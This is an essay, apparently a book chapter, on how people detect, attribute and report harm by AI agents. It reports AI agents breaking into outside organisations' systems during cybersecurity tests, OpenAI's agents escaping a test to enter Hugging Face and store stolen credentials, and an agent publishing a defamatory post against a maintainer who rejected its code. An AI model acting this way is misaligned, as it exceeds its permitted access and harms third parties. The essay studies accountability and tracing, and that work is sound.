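Unlike the people described so far, who could see a patient or read a record, the organisations that Claude models attacked during Anthropic's cybersecurity tests seem to have noticed nothing. Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs after OpenAI reported that its models had entered systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that three organisations were affected. Anthropic tried to notify all three in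 July 2026 and reached two, neither of which had detected the activity. In the most serious case, a model had gained access to a database containing several hundred rows of live data.

These organisations were better placed to notice than most individuals would be, because a company can log who enters its systems. One of the three was a security company, although the disclosure doesn't identify which two Anthropic had reached. When an intruder leaves a service running, the owner has little sign of the intrusion. Knowing how a system normally behaves helps only if somebody is checking the part where something abnormal happened.

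Two organisations are far too few to estimate how often victims miss an intrusion. One advantage over the hospital calls is that these cases didn't depend on anybody having complained, because Anthropic began with its own records and then contacted the victims.

Anthropic's own three-month delay suggests that relying on developers to find failures does not work well either. In a later assessment, Anthropic disclosed a fourth case, from January 2026, which its July search had missed and which it found only in August. For a long time, neither Anthropic nor the affected organisations knew what had happened. Anthropic eventually found out from its own transcripts, which the organisations had no means of searching.

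### Harm that leaves nothing to see

Intrusion is an unusual way to be harmed by an AI agent. More ordinary failures can be just as hard to detect.

A job applicant rejected by a screening agent sees the refusal at once, but they can infer little from it, because a fair system also rejects people and they can't compare their result with the agent's other decisions. If the agent rejects 50 percent of qualified applicants from one group and 60 percent of equally qualified applicants from another, then of every 60 qualified applicants it rejects in the second group, 10 would have got through at the first group's rate. None of the 60 can tell whether they are one of the 10. Knowing themselves well doesn't help, because the fault is a difference in rejection rates between groups of people they have never met.

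Institutions often make failures harder to see by withholding what they know. *Deep opacity and AI* (2025) gives the example of a bank that tells a customer only that "the system has decided", even if it could find out why. According to *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026), institutions usually justify this by citing trade secrecy and the fear that applicants will game the system. The paper argues that the fear of gaming is overstated because applicants have limited power to game even a transparent system.

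A message that never arrives is even harder to notice. Suppose a clinic's agent sends your test result to an old address, and the clinic's log shows the message as sent. You may eventually wonder about the silence if you were expecting the result, though a slow laboratory would explain it just as well. If you didn't know a result was due, you would have no reason to ask. This happens without AI too, as in the survey by Bell and colleagues, where some patients learned only from their notes that a doctor had diagnosed them with a condition such as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat.

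A false record can cause harm far from where it was created. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) discusses SyRI, a system the Dutch government used to flag people as likely to commit fraud. A "high risk" label could spread from one public body to another, each treating it as established, while the person it described was never told. That person might notice that officials had become suspicious or that applications kept failing, but would have no reason to connect these events and would not know there was a record to correct. An AI agent that writes to shared records could pass on an error in the same way, although SyRI was not itself an agent.

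AI already writes records about people, and some contain errors. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey of British general practitioners, 44 percent of the 141 who used AI note-taking tools reported finding errors in 10 to 30 percent of the documentation, although about half considered the errors minor. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* describes a draft note from a heart clinic that advised continuing chemotherapy when the patient had only talked about their history of cancer. The clinician caught the mistake. If the clinician had missed it, the patient would have been the obvious person to spot it, but only if they could read the note.

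### When the operator has to speak first

A reporting line doesn't help people who have no reason to call it. For some failures, then, the operator has to give notice, which means telling affected people, before they complain, what the agent has done.

| Failure | What the person can see unaided | What they need from the operator |
|---|---|---|
| Cancelled booking | The missing seat, but only at check-in | Notice when the cancellation happens, to gain time |
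| Unfair rejection | The refusal, without a comparison | Reasons, the information used, and results across applicants |
| Undelivered message | Nothing, unless they were expecting it | A date to expect it by, given in advance |
| False record | Nothing until someone relies on it | Notice that the record exists, and a copy |
| Intrusion | Often nothing | Notice as soon as the developer or operator finds it |

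If affected people aren't notified, the cancelled booking is the only failure they will reliably discover, and they may discover it too late to get the seat back. A reporting channel for the other four failures would mostly receive reports from people who happened to be expecting a message, found a record by chance or had unusually good logs.

An operator has to give routine notice of consequential actions, including those that look successful, because in the cases that matter most for premise 1 it doesn't know that anything has gone wrong. If a travel company's agent cancelled your flight without being asked, the company's monitor wouldn't detect a problem. But a notice saying "We have cancelled your Friday flight" would let you see the mistake immediately, because you know you never asked for the cancellation.

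The notice also has to reach the right person. In the booking case, a message sent to whoever the agent thought had made the booking would have gone to the stranger, as the confirmation did, so the notice should go to the contact details the airline holds for the reservation. For the same reason, a clinic can't rely on a second message to warn you that the first one failed. It would do better to tell you at the appointment to phone if you have heard nothing by a certain date.

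People stop reading messages that are nearly always unimportant, so operators would have to limit routine notices to actions that are hard to reverse or that others will rely on, such as cancelling a booking or adding a warning to somebody's file. If operators told everyone about every calendar change, people would probably miss the notices that matter.

Even a well-designed notice does little to help affected people detect two of these failures. A rejected applicant who receives reasons may spot a false statement about their qualifications, but they can't see whether the agent rejects people like them more often. Detecting that requires access to many applicants' results. Anthropic could not have sent the three organisations a routine notice, because it did not know that its models were acting on them. Until a developer discovers such an intrusion, the victim's only protection is their own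 monitoring.

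## How to find who is responsible for an agent

Someone who notices a failure still has to find a person who can do something about it. A patient's family knows which hospital to call, but a person harmed by an AI agent may not know whose agent it was, even if they know exactly what happened.

This is the problem of attribution. Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026), in *Who Owns This Agent?*, treat it as a security problem in its own right, and argue that it is hard because different parties hold different pieces of the evidence. When an agent runs on a model hosted by a vendor, the pieces are divided roughly like this:

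| Party | What it can see | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Affected person | The message, cancellation or intrusion, its time, and perhaps an account name or network address | The vendor, the customer account and the operator |
| Vendor | The text going into and out of the model, with the time and the customer account | What the agent then did in the outside world |
| Operator | The task, the permissions and the agent's own log | Often, any sign that the action harmed someone |

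Suppose you write to a vendor to say that an agent is harassing you. The vendor may be running a vast number of sessions (continuous runs of an agent or a conversation), and your complaint contains nothing it can use to find the right one. The operator could match your complaint to the agent immediately, but you don't know who the operator is.

The cancelled booking is one of the easier cases. The airline's records should show which company sent the cancellation, and that company can look up what its agent did. You would have to persuade the airline to check, perhaps with the gate about to close, but you wouldn't need to know that an agent was involved. Finding who is responsible is much harder when an agent acts through its own accounts and only its operator can connect them to a person.

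### The agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a library for drawing charts in the programming language Python. In February 2026, an account called crabby-rathbun proposed a small speed improvement to matplotlib on GitHub, where its developers share code. Willison (2026) noted in *12th February 2026* that the proposal was clearly AI-generated and that the account appeared to belong to an agent running on OpenClaw, a program that lets people run agents on their own machines.

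Shambaugh rejected the agent's code on 10 February because the project requires contributions to come from people. The agent, which used the name MJ Rathbun, then researched him and published a blog post of about 1,100 words accusing him of bias and "gatekeeping". The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1373* dates the incident to 11 February.

Shambaugh already knew that he was dealing with an agent. He had its name, GitHub account and blog, but none of them led to a person. A reader showed him how to extract the account's activity data, which showed that the agent had worked day and night for 59 hours and published the attack eight hours in. He considered this good evidence that the agent had been acting autonomously, but it didn't help him find out who had started it.

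He could only appeal publicly for the owner to come forward. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, on his blog The Shamblog, he asked people running OpenClaw agents to check whether this one was theirs, and said the owner could stay anonymous. To rule out impostors, he asked the owner to prove control of one of the agent's accounts by sending him a unique key and posting the same key from that account.

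The operator came forward anonymously in mid-February. According to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*, the operator apologised and called the project a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to open-source software. They said they had given the agent little guidance and had neither ordered the post nor read it before publication. They had used models from several vendors, so no single company saw all of the agent's activity. The operator says that when the agent passed on negative feedback, they told it to act more professionally. The agent kept running for six days after the post appeared.

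Shambaugh therefore found the operator only because the operator chose to answer. Even then he did not have the operator's name, and the AI Incident Database lists both the deployer and the model as unknown. But he could now contact the operator and ask them to shut the agent down. In the meantime, about a quarter of the people commenting on the dispute had sided with the agent. Shambaugh was also unusually well prepared, because he understood the software and had time to start writing a rebuttal the same day.

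GitHub could have suspended the account without knowing who was behind it, and for many affected people that would be enough for the first day. The operator could still have opened another account or used the agent elsewhere. Shambaugh later asked GitHub to keep the account visible as a public record.

### How Hugging Face learned whose agents had broken in

An organisation with its own security team can have the same problem. Hugging Face detected an intrusion in July 2026, removed the intruder and reconstructed what had happened from more than 17,000 recorded events. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the intrusion to an autonomous agent system. By then the company had called in outside forensic specialists and reported the incident to law enforcement, but it still did not know which model the system used or whether a vendor hosted that model.

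The agents belonged to OpenAI and had got out of an internal test. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but as a customer asking whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's own data. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company's monitoring raised an alert about unusual activity in the test on 19 July, but staff saw no connection with Hugging Face at first. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials, the keys used to log in to its systems, among files the agents had stored on an outside service.

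OpenAI contacted Hugging Face again and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials in its response to the intrusion. Hugging Face added that, in its own investigation, it had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same account on the outside service. OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that its models were responsible.

The server name pointed towards OpenAI, but an outside attacker who had broken into OpenAI could have left the same trace. The exact match between unusual strings in both companies' records was much stronger evidence. Nobody had arranged for that match, and it came a week after the intrusion ended on 13 July. Outsiders waited longer for the full sequence of events. On 29 July, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) still listed when OpenAI realised its role as an unknown.

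The case gives some support to relying on operators' own monitoring. Hugging Face's announcement didn't lead OpenAI to its agents, and OpenAI began to find them only when its own alert went off three days later. But the announcement gave OpenAI's staff something to compare their findings with, and Hugging Face's records helped confirm the link.

Hugging Face had also stopped the intrusion without knowing who was behind it. Identifying who was responsible made it possible to deal with the source and look for other victims. OpenAI later reported that its models had used accounts on four other services during the incident, and said it would notify the services' owners. The case also prompted Anthropic to search its own test records.

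Most cases will be harder than this one. OpenAI was the developer, vendor and operator, so nobody had to work out which customer was responsible. Few affected people can reconstruct thousands of events or publish an announcement that the operator is likely to read.

### How many agents identify themselves

Both investigations would have been shorter if the agents had carried identification. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues) examined public information about 30 prominent agents up to 31 December 2025. For 21 of them, it found no documented practice of disclosing by default that the agent is an AI.

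A program normally identifies itself to a website with a short line of text called a user-agent string. Seven of the 30 agents studied had published a stable string and a range of network addresses that a website could check. Six used strings resembling those of the Chrome browser and connected from home or local addresses, so their visits looked like a person's.

Only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests cryptographically. Each request carries a signature computed with a secret key, and a website can check the signature with a public key that OpenAI publishes. Another program could copy the agent's name, but it couldn't produce a valid signature without the secret key.

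The counts are based on what companies had documented nearly a year ago, not on tests of how the agents behaved. All the companies had a chance to correct their entries, but only four gave substantive comments.

A signature also identifies only the product, not the customer who gave the instruction. A website that receives a signed request from ChatGPT Agent would at least know to contact OpenAI, whereas Hugging Face did not know which company to contact on 16 July. For many other agents, one company supplies the model, another builds the agent and a third deploys it. The AI Agent Index's *Further Details* concludes that no single company is clearly responsible.

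People who know whom to contact may still be unable to get an action reviewed. Of the 63 public documents that Shi and DiFranzo examined, only one clearly described a way to contest an agent's action, and another 28 described one in part. By comparison, 37 clearly described a trace of the agent's actions, such as a log or history. This difference isn't surprising, because developers need traces to find bugs.

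The audit measures only what is publicly visible, and its sample favoured documents with a lot of technical detail, so its proportions don't apply to agents in general. But the gap also appears in the 17 documents that weren't research papers. Nine of them clearly described traces, while only one clearly described a way to contest an action.

### Identifiers and registers

Shi and DiFranzo recommend giving affected people an identifier for the action that involved them, the name of the responsible organisation and a way to get the action corrected. In the booking case, your cancellation notice would carry a reference number and the travel company's contact details. The company could use the number to find the right log entry without having to show you the other customer's request. This would be a cheap solution, but it would only help if the operator were willing to provide it.

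A register of operators could help when an agent has a visible identifier but its operator doesn't want to publish a name. Anyone could read the identifier, but only certain bodies could link it to the operator, as with vehicle number plates. Shambaugh has called for rules on identifying agents and tracing their owners, which platforms would have to enforce. If GitHub had required MJ Rathbun's operator to register, GitHub could have passed on a complaint the same day without telling Shambaugh the operator's name.

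Platforms could demand registration even from people who run agents on their own computers, since those agents need accounts to act on the platform. But every harmless hobbyist would have to register, and a list of names would attract both thieves and officials who want to identify their critics. Platforms would also have to recognise unregistered agents, which is difficult if they look like people using Chrome.

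### Tracing an agent through the vendor's logs

Chocron and colleagues propose a protocol that doesn't require agents to register or identify themselves in advance. It is designed to create the kind of match that linked the OpenAI and Hugging Face investigations by chance.

1. The affected person reports the agent to an authorised body, such as a police force or a platform's abuse team.
2. The authorised body places a distinctive string, called a canary, where the agent will read it. If the agent answers messages, this could be a made-up reference code in a reply. If it keeps returning to a website, the code could go on a page there.
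3. The agent sends what it has read to its model, so the string enters the vendor's log together with the time and the customer account.
4. The authorised body notes when the agent read the string, and asks each participating vendor to search a short period around that time.
5. A vendor that finds a match can warn the operator or suspend the account. It can also give the account details to the authorised body for investigation or legal proceedings.

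The affected person then has to find only the authorised body, which could run a shared phone line like Queensland's.

Even a short code can single out one session. If each of its six characters is a random letter or digit, there are 36 possibilities for each position and 36⁶ = 2,176,782,336 possible codes, or about 2.2 billion. Suppose that a vendor has a million sessions active during a ten-minute period, and that each happens to contain one unrelated random code of the same length. The expected number of accidental matches is

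1,000,000 ÷ 2,176,782,336 ≈ 0.0005,

or about one false match in every 2,200 searches.

The short period is essential because a year contains about 52,600 ten-minute periods, so searching the whole year at the same level of activity would produce about 24 accidental matches. The figure of a million sessions is invented, but a longer code would keep accidental matches rare even if the real figure were much higher, since each extra character divides the expected number of matches by 36. In some of their tests, Chocron and colleagues used a standard 36-character random identifier, which makes an accidental match practically impossible.

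A match proves only that a session contained the code. If the authorised body posted the code in a public GitHub comment, other agents might read it within the same few minutes, and so might chatbots that people had asked about the dispute. Shambaugh, for example, asked several chatbots to research his case. Sending the code to the agent in a private message would avoid most of these false matches. Where that isn't possible, the authorised body could post a different code later and look for an account whose sessions contained both.

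Matching an agent to its operator does not settle who is to blame, since hidden instructions on a web page can redirect the agent against the operator's wishes. The operator is still the right person to contact first, because they can switch the agent off.

Chocron and colleagues tested the protocol with simulated operators who were not trying to avoid tracing, and recovered every reference code they had put into a conversation and every identifier they had planted in a web server's responses. The main difficulty was getting these strings to the model. Some agents first use a language model to extract the important parts of a web page, and this removed some of the strings. For the eight kinds of visible placement shown in the results, more than 60 percent still got through. A phone agent could also mishear a code read aloud.

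When an exact code is unlikely to survive, the authorised body can use a much less precise combination of features, such as the caller's mood and the topic of the conversation. In one test on written conversations, the researchers inserted five features and counted a match if the detector found at least three. The detector identified 96.4 percent of the marked conversations but also matched 1.5 percent of the unmarked ones, which would be about 15,000 false matches in a million sessions. Requiring six features out of nine cut the false matches to 0.2 percent, or about 2,000 in a million, but found only 79 percent of the marked conversations. The body can therefore use these features to narrow a search, but will usually need other evidence to identify the right session.

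The tests used synthetic conversations, stored web pages and purpose-built hacking exercises. The speed test covered at most 13,000 documents, far fewer than a large vendor would have to search. The results show that the matching works, but not that vendors would run such searches promptly for strangers.

The authorised body may not always need to plant a canary. Chocron and colleagues count any sufficiently long text the agent reads as a possible canary, provided no other session contains it during the period searched. If the travel company's agent had used your booking reference to cancel the seat, a vendor could search for that reference around the time of the cancellation.

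Hugging Face could have used the stolen credentials for the same purpose. Once the company had revoked them, an authorised body could safely have asked each vendor whether any session between 11 and 13 July had contained them. OpenAI might then have found its agents several days earlier, but only if it had searched its internal tests as well as its customers' sessions.

### Objections to tracing

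Under the protocol, vendors would search the private sessions of many people who have done nothing wrong. Chocron and colleagues reply that the search takes place inside the vendor, so the authorised body requesting it never sees unrelated sessions. Operators don't have to reveal their identity unless a search finds them. Vendors would accept requests only from authorised bodies with a legitimate reason, and would record each request for auditors.

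These safeguards should stop a curious or vindictive individual from using the system to identify someone. They protect less against an authorised body that abuses its powers, such as a government trying to find out who runs an agent that criticises it. An audit might reveal the abuse only after the critic had been identified. Requiring independent approval before a vendor hands over a name would reduce this risk. The approval step need not delay urgent help, because the vendor can warn the operator or pause the account without revealing who the operator is.

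Privacy also limits what the protocol can find. The protocol depends on vendors keeping the text of sessions for some time, and a vendor that has promised to delete that text immediately would have nothing to search.

Vendors may also object to the work involved, especially if every request goes to all of them. The protocol keeps the search small by limiting it to a short period, and the authorised body screens reports before passing them on. A few vendors could cover much of the market, since most of the agents studied by Staufer and colleagues relied on the GPT, Claude or Gemini models. The search could still work when an operator uses several vendors, as MJ Rathbun's did, because the vendor whose model processed the marked message should have a record of it.

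Searching is probably the easy part, however. Somebody has to screen the reports, check the matches and decide whether to suspend a customer. Chocron and colleagues use the United States' national database of software flaws to show why manual investigation can't keep up. Its staff processed nearly 42,000 entries in 2025, 45 percent more than in any previous year, and the backlog still grew. A tracing service could develop a similar backlog, because speeding up searches would not add people to review the results.

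The hardest cases are agents whose models run on private hardware, where no vendor has a log. Chocron and colleagues exclude these from the protocol. They argue that most operators of capable agents will prefer hosted models because they are stronger and easier to use. The protocol also covers openly available models when a company hosts them.

That reply covers many agents, but private hardware is already practical for demanding work. When commercial models refused to process the attack data, Hugging Face analysed an intrusion into its systems by running an open-weight model, which anyone can download, on its own machines. If someone runs a harmful agent on private hardware, the people it affects have to rely on the platforms where it acts to suspend it or contact a registered owner. If the platforms do neither, those people can only appeal to the operator in public, as Shambaugh did.

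## Who uses a channel and who does not

Someone who has noticed a failure and found whom to contact may still say nothing. Premise 3, that enough affected people do report, depends on uptake, which can be written as a fraction:

uptake = people who report a failure ÷ people with reason to report it

Uses of a channel are fairly easy to count because calls and forms leave a record. English hospitals had logged more than 19,000 Martha's Rule calls by the end of July 2026, according to Healthcare Today. An uptake rate should compare uses with the number of people the failure affected, including those who never realised it, but organisations rarely know that number. For Martha's Rule, it would cover patients who were getting worse without an adequate response. Hospitals can't easily count them, because they would presumably have responded to the ones they knew about. For the booking agent, it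 would cover every passenger who lost a seat they still wanted, but the travel company's log lists those cancellations as completed tasks. NHS England's monthly figures don't include the number of people with reason to call, so they can't be used to calculate an uptake rate for Martha's Rule.

### How reports get lost

To report a failure, a person has to recognise that something has gone wrong, know that a channel exists, be willing to use it, and be able to use it. Using it may require a phone, the right language, or the details that a form asks for. The table follows 1,000 affected people through these steps. The percentages are invented, and each applies to the people left after the previous step.

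| Step | Share who get past it | People left |
|---|---|---|
| Recognises a failure | 60% | 600 |
| Knows the channel exists | 50% | 300 |
| Is willing to use it | 60% | 180 |
| Is able to use it | 70% | 126 |

At each step, at most half of the people who reach it drop out, but only about one in eight affected people ends up reporting. Telling everyone about the channel would double reports to 252, still from only a quarter of the people affected.

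By the same arithmetic, most reports can come from one group even when another group is harmed just as much. Suppose 500 of the 1,000 people are confident and well informed, and have an 80 percent chance of getting past each step, while the other 500 have a 40 percent chance. The confident half will send about 205 reports, or 94 percent of the total, and the other half will send about 13. A twofold difference at each step therefore produces a sixteenfold difference in reports.

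Uneven use of a reporting channel is especially harmful when a fault mostly affects people who don't report it. For example, an airline's agent that matches reservations by surname will make the most mistakes with common surnames, and a few surnames are very common in some immigrant communities. If many passengers with those surnames struggle to complain in the airline's language, the fault could last a long time even though other customers complain readily.

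### Who has heard of Martha's Rule

In September 2025, researchers working with Picker and YouGov surveyed 2,047 members of the public for the interim evaluation of Martha's Rule. NHS England reports that 32 percent had heard of the rule, 83 percent of them through the news. Only about 5 percent of the whole sample had therefore heard of it solely from other sources, such as hospital posters. People with a higher education were four times more likely to know about the rule, and awareness was 40 percent higher in upper income groups.

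Most people in a public survey have no immediate use for Martha's Rule, but a study at a Welsh hospital suggests that many don't learn about such schemes even when a relative goes into hospital. Ysbyty Gwynedd, which has 500 beds, introduced a similar scheme on all its adult wards in April 2023 and advertised it with leaflets, posters and television coverage. *Patient and relative understanding of Martha's Rule* (Jeffrey, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) describes interviews there with 168 patients and relatives in June 2025. Only 11 already knew about the scheme, and six of those were healthcare workers.

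About four in five people who read the leaflet understood when to call, whom to call and how. But a quarter of the interviewees didn't know what "clinical deterioration" meant, and the scheme's local name, Call for Concern, reminded one woman of Neighbourhood Watch. About a third of the people invited were too confused or delirious to take part, so the results leave out many of the patients who would find the scheme hardest to use.

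Seven interviewees, or about 42 in every 1,000, said they would already have used the service if they had known about it. English hospitals received roughly 0.8 calls per 1,000 admissions in March 2026. The two rates aren't strictly comparable, because interviewing whoever is on a ward reaches many long-stay patients, the Welsh figure includes relatives, and people can easily say they would have phoned. But even if only one of the seven had really phoned, the rate would have been about 6 in 1,000. The numbers are tiny, but they suggest that many people with reason to call don't.

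People who have heard of a channel may also misunderstand what it is for. Healthwatch Swindon's *Martha's Rule: getting the right help with it matters most* (2026) reports that 43 percent of 115 survey respondents had heard of the rule, but many people confused it with other services, especially PALS, the hospital advice service that handles ordinary questions and complaints. Someone who contacts PALS because their father is getting worse could lose hours. Other people make the opposite mistake and take complaints about waiting times to the emergency team. Wilkins's *Martha's Rule—Learning from others* (2026) reports that trusts have responded by giving families clearer guidance on which route to use for which concern.

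The interim evaluation also identified groups who face particular barriers, including isolated people, young people without a guardian, older adults, and people with disabilities, cognitive impairments or poor literacy. People from poorer backgrounds, people from ethnic minorities and people who have difficulty with the language also face barriers. Many of them are the patients who most need someone to speak up for them.

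### Why patients stay silent

Better publicity can't help people who know about a reporting channel but are afraid to use it. *Patient and family activated escalation systems* (Déom, Welch and Vindrola-Padros, 2026) reviewed 35 studies of schemes like Martha's Rule. Low awareness of the schemes came up in 16 of the studies, but patients and families also commonly described anxiety about speaking up and fear of damaging their relationship with staff.

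Some people defer to healthcare staff or expect staff not to listen. In interviews for *Exploring anticipated barriers to engagement with Martha's Rule*, people from a range of ethnic and cultural backgrounds described feeling at the mercy of staff, particularly where their culture encouraged deference to authority. They thought that refugees, people in the country illegally, older people and socially disadvantaged people would be least likely to use the rule. These were predictions, and the researchers did not count calls.

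Others worry about what staff will think of them. The review *When Personalization Does Not Change Care* describes focus groups in which people feared that staff would label them difficult. In *Patients', Relatives' and Healthcare Professionals' Experiences and Perceptions of Raising Concerns*, many patients and relatives feared overstepping the professionals' role, and some didn't know they could ask anyone beyond the nurse on duty. Even relatives who worked in healthcare had trouble working out how to get help. A few people complained formally because they thought it was the only option left.

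The most serious fear is that speaking up will lead to worse care. One mother in Wales told Jeffrey and colleagues that staff might treat her child worse if they saw the outreach team arrive, and another said that using the service "feels like whistleblowing". A patient quoted in *Seeing It from Both Sides* feared that staff would become awkward with her if she offended them. The fear may be strongest in people who need the same staff for years. *I just have to take it* describes patients with chronic kidney disease who recognised that their safety in hospital was at risk but were reluctant to report it. They depended on their providers for future care. They had a safety line to call, but many didn't know about it, and there were no signs for it in any patient area.

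Trust, like fear, can keep people from using a channel. A man in his seventies told Jeffrey and colleagues that he would ignore information about the scheme because he didn't expect to deteriorate with so many staff around him. He would usually be right, but if he did deteriorate, he would be slow to call.

How far these reasons apply to AI agents depends mostly on how much power the operator has over the affected person. You can complain about the cancelled flight without much fear, because you can book with another company next time. A tenant whose landlord uses an agent to schedule repairs has more to lose, as does a job applicant who hopes to apply to the same employer again. Anonymity would protect them if they reported a general fault, but it is much less useful for an urgent review, since the landlord can't send someone to fix a boiler without knowing whose it is.

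### More calls from poorer areas

Despite these barriers, 26.1 percent of deterioration calls in the first 18 months of Martha's Rule concerned patients from the most deprived fifth of areas in England, compared with 14.5 percent from the least deprived fifth.

Poorer people tend to be in worse health, so some of this gap reflects who is in hospital. NHS England therefore compares calls up to March 2026 with finished consultant episodes, which are periods of hospital care under one consultant.

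| Patient's area | Share of hospital episodes | Share of deterioration calls |
|---|---|---|
| Most deprived fifth | 21.3% | 25.8% |
| Least deprived fifth | 18.2% | 14.5% |

Per hospital episode, patients from the most deprived areas were the subject of about one and a half times as many deterioration calls as patients from the least deprived areas. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show equal access, because the number of hospital episodes doesn't measure how often patients got worse without an adequate response. If that happened equally often in both groups, uptake was one and a half times as high in the most deprived group, but if it happened twice as often in that group, its uptake was about a quarter lower. The published data don't show which of these is closer to the truth.

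The figures also describe the patient, even when someone else made the call. Staff made more than a quarter of the deterioration calls, and a nurse's call on behalf of a patient from a poor area doesn't show that the patient's family felt able to call. Deprivation data were also missing for 8 percent of calls, compared with 3 percent of hospital episodes, and many calls came from hospitals that had volunteered for the scheme early.

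The comparison looks less favourable for patients from "other ethnic groups", a category that excludes White, Asian, Black and Mixed. They accounted for 2.9 percent of hospital episodes but only 2.0 percent of deterioration calls. Patients whose recorded language wasn't English accounted for about 4 percent of deterioration calls, but NHS England had no equivalent figure for all inpatients.

NIHR's *National Martha's Rule Summative Evaluation* lists as an unanswered question whether the rule works across all groups. The Health Research Authority's *Summative evaluation of Martha's Rule* describes plans to observe wards and interview patients and relatives at 16 trusts. These interviews need not be limited to people who called, so researchers could use them to find people who were worried, felt ignored and stayed silent.

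### Counting failures without waiting for reports

Research on the side effects of medicines shows how to estimate the total number of problems, including those that go unreported. Hospitals or family doctors monitor a group of patients closely and count the side effects that occur. Researchers then compare that count with the number of reports the official system received. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites an estimate that UK doctors and other health professionals formally reported 10 percent or less of all side effects, and a systematic review that found as many as 94 percent went unreported.

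Even severe harm can go unreported. Over six years, Canada had 674 cases of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening reaction in which the skin peels away, but its national monitoring programme received reports of only 4 percent of them. At one Australian hospital, by contrast, staff reported 72 percent of 81 severe skin reactions to drugs. Reporting rates can therefore vary widely between systems even when the harm is similar, which is a reason not to apply one system's rate to another.

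These figures cover professionals, who know what a side effect is and have some responsibility for reporting it. According to *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*, patients probably under-report too, and missing reports could delay decisions to withdraw a drug.

The travel company could measure uptake in the same way, by phoning a random sample of 2,000 passengers whose bookings the agent had cancelled and asking whether they had wanted the cancellation. If 40 hadn't, and only two of those had complained, uptake would be 5 percent, and the company would also learn about the other 38 mistakes.

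### What complaints about AI can show

Without a count of everyone who encountered a failure, complaints about AI can't show what share of those people reported it. A rise in chatbot complaints to a consumer agency might mean more harm, more users or wider knowledge that the agency accepts such complaints. Residents who collect their own list of incidents with delivery robots can show that people are willing to report, but not how many others saw a collision and didn't report it.

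Two separate lists of incidents make it possible to estimate the total, including incidents on neither list. Suppose residents have recorded 60 robot incidents and the operator has received reports of 80, with 12 on both lists. The operator's list then contains 12 of the residents' 60 incidents, or 20 percent. If it contains the same share of all incidents, the total is about 80 ÷ 0.2 = 400. Ecologists use this method, called capture–recapture, to estimate animal populations. It assumes that the lists are independent. If the same residents tend to report to both, the overlap will be too large and the true total will be more than 400.

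Sometimes nobody affected by a failure reports it. The two organisations that Anthropic reached about its models' intrusions had not noticed them, so neither could have reported them.

Awareness also seems to be poor. Longpre and colleagues found that many AI researchers don't know about the reporting routes at OpenAI and Anthropic, and members of the public are unlikely to know more. Some people will not look for an AI reporting route, because many agents don't identify themselves as AI. None of this evidence shows what share of the public harmed by AI agents uses a reporting channel. Researchers could at least survey people on whether they know where to complain, as was done for Martha's Rule, but that would measure awareness rather than use.

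### Asking people instead of waiting for them

Organisations usually respond to low uptake with more publicity or a better form. Under Martha's Rule, staff ask patients every day whether they are getting better or worse, which doesn't depend on the patient knowing about a reporting channel.

NHS England calls this the patient wellness question. Between June 2025 and March 2026, staff had asked it in 1,854 cases that led to a deterioration call, and it prompted 448 of those calls (24 percent). Of those 448 calls, 80 percent led to a transfer or another change in treatment, compared with 71 percent of the calls made for other reasons. The question therefore seems to prompt useful calls, although some of those patients might have got help without it. NHS England doesn't publish how often patients said they were getting worse and nothing followed.

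The available evidence on other remedies is mixed.

| Remedy | Evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Posters and leaflets on display | 93% of interviewees in Wales were unaware of the scheme after two years | People may not notice or remember them |
| Giving someone a leaflet to read | About four in five of the same interviewees then understood when and how to call | Tested immediately, and less use to people who can't read it |
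| Inviting people to report problems | A randomised survey found greater willingness to speak up | Measured responses to an imagined situation |
| Asking a routine question | The reason for 24% of deterioration calls where staff had asked it | Depends on staff asking and acting on the answer |
| An online form for AI flaws | Security researchers used one to refile flaws they already knew about | Doesn't show whether the public would find or complete it |

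*When Personalization Does Not Change Care* reports the randomised survey, which is the only experiment in the table. None of the evidence compares a routine question directly with posters or a form, but several other findings favour asking. In the Melbourne study of children, staff who asked found a worried adult in about a fifth of visits, far more than the share of English admissions that lead to a call. Many of those adults would have had no reason to request an urgent review, so the gap doesn't show how many calls are missing. Patients and families in *A cross-sectional survey analysis of patient and family knowledge* also found it a significant help when staff were willing to start a conversation about their concerns.

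The objection to asking patients and families is that their answers go to the ward staff, who may be the people failing to respond. Déom and colleagues found that patients and families seem more comfortable when staff raise the alarm for them than when they have to call a separate team themselves. But staff raise the alarm through the ordinary chain of command, and the direct phone line exists because that chain sometimes fails. Martha's Rule sensibly includes both routes. Staff also have to remember to ask. In Melbourne they recorded an answer in only a third of eligible visits, and the interim evaluation found that English trusts could use their wellness questionnaires more consistently.

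An operator could put a similar question in the notices it already has to send. A text message about the cancelled flight could end, "Reply NO if you didn't want this." If such messages got all 1,000 people in the invented example past the first two steps, 420 would report instead of 126. Replies should also go to someone outside the booking team, or be easy to send there, for the same reason that hospitals need a phone line as well as a question.

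This only works for people the operator can contact. It would not have reached Shambaugh, because the agent's operator didn't know about the attack until after publication. A delivery company can't text a pedestrian its robot has knocked over, but it can print a phone number and the robot's ID number on the robot's side. Such a label is a kind of poster, and the Welsh results give reason not to expect much from posters, but the label is in front of people when they need it.

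The travel company could test the text message cheaply by adding the question to a random half of its cancellation notices. It could then compare how many genuine mistakes passengers reported in each half, and which passengers reported them.

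## How much a single report tells

When you phone a travel company to say that its AI agent cancelled your flight by mistake, the person who answers has to decide how seriously to take you before knowing whether you are right. That depends on the signal quality of your call, which is how much it changes the estimated chance that a real and serious failure has happened.

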